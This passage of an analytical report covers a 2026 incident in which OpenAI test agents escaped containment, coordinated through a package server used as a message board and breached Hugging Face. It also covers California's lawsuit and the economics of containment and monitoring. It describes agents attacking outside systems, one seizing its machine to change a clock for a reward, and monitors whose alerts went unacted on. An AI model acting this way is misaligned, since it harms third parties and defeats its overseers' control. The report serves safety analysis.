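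METR found that many more agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The attack wound down after many runs ended on 12 July, before OpenAI had discovered it. METR does not know why so many runs stopped at the same point.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June, the monitoring worked and responders found the right test, but the test continued.

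When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, and OpenAI had spent 5 July cleaning up after its own agents. Nobody connected these clues until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

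OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about the agents' takeover of its own cluster. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked *ExploitGym* from running and at first denied its research containers all outbound access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another little-used saved version from the same family. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

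### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI stresses that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, so there was no patch to install beforehand. It says it designed its controls for the threat as it understood it at the time. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

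This is a good defence of the original design. In April 2026 few engineers would have expected models in training to use a package server as a message board, even though OpenAI had warned in general terms a year earlier that models might get past sandboxes.

The hindsight argument is less convincing from 26 May. OpenAI lists unauthorised outbound traffic among the risks its network controls were meant to address, so agents on the internet were a plain sign, even at the time, that the controls had failed.

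The decision of 7 July is the hardest to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents in its hacking tests had found a previously unknown flaw in this server and used it to take control. It could not have known which flaw they would find next, but it had good reason to expect one. In the responders' favour, patching a server and putting it back into service is normal practice, and a human intruder who loses one way in usually needs time to find another. But the responders were working at the pace of an ordinary intrusion. These tests involved tens of thousands of agents, by METR's count, and OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.

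### California's lawsuit

On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote in a letter from several states that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena.

On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, broke its own policies, and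 misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. The state blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

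The penalties could be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court could reach a very different count, for example by treating misleading statements as separate violations. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

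International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when California sued.

OpenAI's own chronology supports much of the allegation that it "ignored or missed" warning signs, and there is evidence of both faults. Staff saw the warning on 27 June and let the test continue, and nobody appears to have noticed that agents were on the internet from 8 July. The state is too generous to OpenAI when it repeats a claim, which it attributes to the company, that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access on 26 May, and responders had found agents in control of Artifactory on 5 July.

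The allegation about culture is harder to assess. OpenAI resumed hacking tests within two days of a serious compromise, which could mean that it put speed first or that responders believed they had fixed the problem. Internal messages from 5 to 7 July could help show which, but the state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted external communications.

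California's suit also covers the escape of 20 September, which happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is right, faster detection had not yet solved the problem of 27 June.

In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Other labs, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the allegation about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports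 that OpenAI had admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

No formal answer from OpenAI was public by early December, and none was due, since defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the court papers. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI also said in its defence that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This appears to refer to METR's investigation. METR accepted no payment for that work, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

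METR's findings are strong evidence of what agents did in the second week of July, but they provide almost no check on the decisions described here. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the company's response, or its plans for fixing the problems. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not verify its claims.

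The work was also quick for an incident of this size. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 very long records of individual runs and the contents of the message board, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity.

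OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says the text discloses any other removals that were important to its conclusions. It also says that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

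The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the sighting on 26 May, the advice of 27 June and the decision on 7 July to resume. In August the company wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals.

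## What tighter containment costs, and how to compare it with the risk

Keeping OpenAI's hacking tests offline after the repair of 6 July would have delayed one kind of research, but the breach that followed delayed much more. OpenAI halted a large part of the work in its research clusters from 20 July. Anthropic, which had begun tightening its own systems in April, has since postponed training its next model. Neither company has published a total cost.

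### OpenAI's pauses

Besides blocking outbound access and removing Artifactory, OpenAI deleted the private links between its research containers and WebCache. It also required every workload in the container service to run in a microVM, the kind of sandbox Abhishek Bhardwaj had recommended earlier that month. These measures stopped legitimate research along with the tests that had gone wrong.

Restoring the work took much longer than stopping it, because staff had to clear each workload separately. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments ahead of other work. That order makes sense, since delaying safety research can make later models riskier.

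OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI tested its safeguards in smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it was also responding to Astra's possible Critical rating. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from repairing the research environment and how much from having built a more dangerous model. OpenAI said the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

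OpenAI's expanded monitoring will take computing power for as long as the company trains models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger systems that need more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips could run about 17% less monitored work than before.

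### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

Anthropic's main expense was staff time. In April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of reinforcement learning and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If an engineer costs $300 an hour and the average reassignment lasted ten weeks, the 150 engineers alone cost about $18 million. The hourly rate and the duration are both guesses, and the total leaves out the researchers and the delayed features.

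That same spring, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks a model practises on and the rules for rewarding it, for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on, and reinstated the affected environments only after repairing them. It's hard to call the pause purely a cost, since the models presumably learned more from working tasks than from broken ones.

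All this work missed the tests in which Claude attacked real organisations, because those tests ran on an outside firm's machines. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several more weeks.

In the largest delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on 30 November. He said the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has also built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000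 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic also plans to replace outside software packages with versions it writes itself, with Claude's help. This would reduce its exposure to attacks like the one on LiteLLM. But new code hasn't been through the years of attacks and fixes that popular packages have, a drawback Anthropic learned about when the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed.

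### How much a six-week delay matters

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already disclosed in October, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it had held back pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the company also warned in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

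The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate from the project's model that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continued while pretraining waited, which preserved much of the progress. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI automated more of AI development, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

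The two views are compatible because a company can lose six weeks on one product while the field as a whole loses almost nothing. A delay of two or three days is disappointing for anyone who hopes it will give society more time to prepare, but the estimate is encouraging for a lab deciding whether better security is worth the delay. It suggests that a pause in one stage of training sets research back by much less than the length of the pause.

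techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic's products kept shipping in the meantime. This is a fair warning against treating a lab's stated delay as a measurement. It applies to OpenAI's "great cost" as well.

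### When people stop reading the warnings

Tighter controls also demand attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so a careful person would approve them too. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the requests piled up, which is known as approval fatigue. A rule that requires a person to approve every step can therefore lead people to approve steps without really considering them.

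Tighter containment saved time when Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox. The sandbox allows reading, limits writing to the project's folder and blocks the network by default. The agent can work within these rules without asking permission. Permission requests fell by 84%, so a user who used to see 100 of them now sees 16 and can spend six times as long on each.

Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked. This kind of oversight depends on a person noticing when an agent goes wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups. Anthropic later added an automated check that catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, but the sandbox still has to contain the rest.

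Reviewers inside a lab tire in a similar way. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for disproving serious alerts could run into the same problem. The deadline will work if such alerts are rare, but if several arrive every night, staff will be under pressure to find reasons to call them false.

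### When isolation hides what happens inside

Companies usually install security software on their computers to watch for suspicious programs. Customers' security teams asked Anthropic why theirs could not see what Claude was doing inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked the security software, which saw the whole virtual machine as one opaque program.

Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of Cowork's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A lab that moves its research workloads into virtual machines, as OpenAI has done, also has to decide how to monitor them. It can put a sensor inside each machine, but an agent that gains full control of the machine may be able to disable it. It can monitor from outside, but then it will see network traffic and few of the commands that caused it. It can also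 do both, which is safer but costs more.

Full isolation also made Cowork fragile, because any failure while the virtual machine was starting left the product unusable. Anthropic fixed this by moving the program that directs Claude out of the virtual machine and keeping the code that Claude runs inside it. Anthropic judges that security suffered little, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. To find changes like this, which add convenience with little loss of security, a lab has to ask what each barrier protects.

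### When a closed door makes a task impossible

Blocking a connection can also make an ordinary task impossible. This happened to the agent whose spreadsheet task needed files from Google Drive, and it responded by attacking the package server. OpenAI found other cases when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

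The hacking test in July shows the effect on a larger scale. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of *ExploitGym* but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. *ExploitGym* had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible.

An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Difficulty probably also made agents more likely to probe their sandbox and find the message board, because hard tasks take longer and agents that worked longer were more likely to do so. The generous limits OpenAI had set on reasoning probably contributed too.

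OpenAI could have removed most of this pressure without losing much. Tasks that no model has ever solved can't show which of two existing models is better. They are useful mainly for detecting a large improvement in a new model. A lab could run them separately in its most closed environment, limit how long agents may keep trying, and use the remaining 700 tasks for routine comparisons.

Anthropic has found that flawed training environments, including those a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. To see how much, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did nothing as serious in the same simulated hacking tests. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of impossible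 tasks, but it's a good reason to check whether each new restriction makes existing tasks impossible to solve without cheating. If a lab blocks internet access and keeps training on tasks that need it, it will be training the model to look for holes in the sandbox.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a lab employs 500 researchers, and new controls cost each of them two hours a week in failed installations, approvals and waiting. At $300 an hour, the controls cost:

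500 × 2 × $300 × 52 weeks = $15.6 million a year

Suppose also that the controls guard against a breach that would cost $500 million in total. They pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of that breach by at least 3.1 percentage points (15.6/500), for example from 5% to 1.9%.

But the lab may not bear the whole loss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers and replace its credentials. If the lab expects to pay only 40% of the $500 million, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, the breach costs it $200 million. The same controls are worth buying only if they cut the probability by at least 7.8 percentage points.

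| Time each researcher loses | Cost a year | Cut in yearly probability needed if the lab bears the whole loss | Cut needed if the lab bears 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes a week | $3.9 million | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Two hours a week | $15.6 million | 3.1 points | 7.8 points |
| A full day (eight hours) a week | $62.4 million | 12.5 points | 31.2 points |

Whether a cut of 3.1 points is realistic depends on how likely a breach is to begin with, which people tend to underestimate when running many tests. A 1 in 10,000 chance of escape on each run becomes a 63% chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs. Controls that cut the chance per run tenfold reduce the overall chance to about 10%. To get it below 1%, the lab would need to cut the chance per run to about one in a million.

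Most escapes will not cost $500 million, so suppose that one in twenty does. Each run then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing such a loss, and 10,000 runs have a 4.9% chance of causing at least one. The expected loss is about $24 million a year, of which the lab bears just under $10 million. Controls costing $15.6 million would be worth the money to society as a whole if they prevented about two-thirds of the risk, but the lab would lose money on them even if they prevented all of it.

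A lab that honestly compares its own costs and benefits will spend too little on containment, because other people bear some of the losses from its failures. This is the main economic argument for liability and regulation. California's lawsuit would reduce the problem for OpenAI if a court made the company bear more of those losses.

The result also depends on who must follow the rules. Suppose the lab applies the strict controls only to its hacking tests, and the 20 people who run them each lose a full day a week. The cost would be about $2.5 million, and the controls would break even if they cut the probability of the $500 million breach by half a percentage point, or by 1.25 points if the lab bears 40% of the loss. Most of the danger in July came from one kind of workload, and limiting the strictest rules to that kind is far cheaper than slowing everyone down.

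### The Gordon-Loeb model

The comparison above asks whether one set of controls is worth buying. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who study the economics of security, asked in 2002 how much a firm should spend in total. Their model gives a firm a loss L if a breach happens and a probability v of that breach if it spends nothing extra. After spending z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The firm's net benefit is

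(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

and the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra spending always reduces the probability, but by diminishing amounts, and that enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes. They also assumed that the firm makes one decision for one period and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses. They proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss v × L.

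In one simple case, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective spending is. The best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α if αvL is greater than one, and zero otherwise. This amount is at most a quarter of the expected loss, a share it reaches when αvL equals four. For functions in the same family that fall more steeply, the maximum share rises toward 37%.

In the example, a lab with a 10% yearly chance of a $500 million breach has an expected loss of $50 million a year and, under the model, should spend at most about $18 million. The $15.6 million programme is within this limit. If the lab bears only 40% of the loss, the limit falls to about $7 million. The programme could still barely pay for itself by cutting the probability from 10% to 2%, but under the model a smaller programme would do better.

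The 37% limit does not always hold. The computer scientist Jan Willemson later constructed a function that meets the original conditions but for which the best level of spending reaches half of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the best level can approach the entire expected loss.

### Why such estimates are weak for AI labs

The model's smooth curve doesn't match what happened to OpenAI. Each of OpenAI's repairs in early July took effort, but agents got around all of them. Disconnecting the package server from hacking tests would have closed that route at once. When protection improves in jumps like this, spending a little more may achieve nothing until the lab spends enough to remove the connection, so a rule based on steadily shrinking returns can lead it to stop too early.

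The model also assumes a fixed attacker, but a lab's AI models improve every few months. A probability measured on last year's model is therefore likely to be too low for this year's. In Anthropic's review, Claude attacked a real system in one run in 23,500, which would mean a 35% chance of at least one attack in 10,000 runs. That 35% is a poor basis for planning, because four of the six runs with attacks involved the same company, most of the tests had no internet access, and newer models may behave better or attack more skilfully.

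Runs are also not independent. Agents that share a message board can pass one another an escape route, so one escape can quickly lead to hundreds. For a given average rate of escape, this clustering makes both an escape-free year and a disastrous year more likely. The formula with 10,000 separate chances does not account for this.

Losses are at least as hard to estimate. The agents at Hugging Face could have done far more damage than they did, and OpenAI's own framework covers harm worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster has an expected cost of $50 million, about twice that of the 4.9% chance of a $500 million breach. Past incidents cannot show whether the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 10,000, ten times higher or effectively zero, so the largest term in the calculation has the least evidence behind it. A risk-neutral model also compares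 the two cases only by expected cost, although a society can recover from the smaller loss and perhaps not from the larger.

The burden of tighter containment is uncertain too. Losing two hours of a researcher's time might delay nothing, or might leave thousands of expensive chips idle overnight. Damage from a failure can also outlast the year in which it happened. For example, OpenAI trained a model while its agents had a message board, and the model probably learned to look for one.

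I would still do the arithmetic, hedged as it has to be.

The arithmetic is more useful for ranking controls than for deciding how much to spend in total. It shows that restrictions on 20 people need far less justification than restrictions on 500, whatever the probability of a breach.

### Separate test sites

The most thorough control is a physically separate site, with its own machines and no network link to the internet or the rest of the lab. Software could come in through a one-way data diode. The best argument for such a site is that it relies less on the estimates above. On 20 September, after two months of hardening, one of OpenAI's models still got online through a wrong setting, which couldn't happen at a site with no physical connection to the internet. If a site removed all the risk in the worked example, it would be worth up to $24 million a year to society, but less than $10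 million to the lab.

Giving a separate test site access to the model is awkward. If the lab copies the weights to the site, it has to provide costly chips there and guard a second copy of its most valuable asset. If the weights stay in the main cluster, the site needs a link to them, and the program at the cluster's end has to handle whatever the agents send. The second design is cheaper, but the site is no longer fully separate. Anthropic's new restricted clusters are a step towards the first design, although they are meant to prevent theft of the weights, not to contain tests.

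A separate site for hacking tests would also not have contained much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's first message board appeared during ordinary training, when an agent was trying to get a protein file. Claude sent its false police tip while practising on web pages. Reinforcement learning uses a large share of a lab's computing power, so moving all of it to separate sites would mean rebuilding most of the research environment.

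Both companies argue that security controls won't be enough. Anthropic describes its July incidents as a failure of operational security and also of alignment, because the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Containment can stop a model from acting on that willingness during a test, but customers will later give the released model access to the internet.

Changing how a model behaves can also take little work. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside their task during *ExploitGym*, and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce this more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would lower a 1 in 10,000 chance per run to 1 in a million, and the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs from 63% to 1%. The experiments were preliminary, though, and the reduction might be smaller for agents that work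 longer or exchange messages. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability may also leave such instructions out.

Some critics think neither approach is adequate at the current pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down enough to build AI safely, but that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. They disagree about whether anyone will soon know how to make much more capable systems safe, and better test sites would not settle that.

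Physical separation is probably worthwhile for the hacking tests. They are a small part of a lab's work, they give models a reason to attack, and most of the tools they need can be installed beforehand. A lab can start before it has a new building by removing the package server, the web cache and every stored credential from those tests. OpenAI did roughly this across its whole research environment after the breach.
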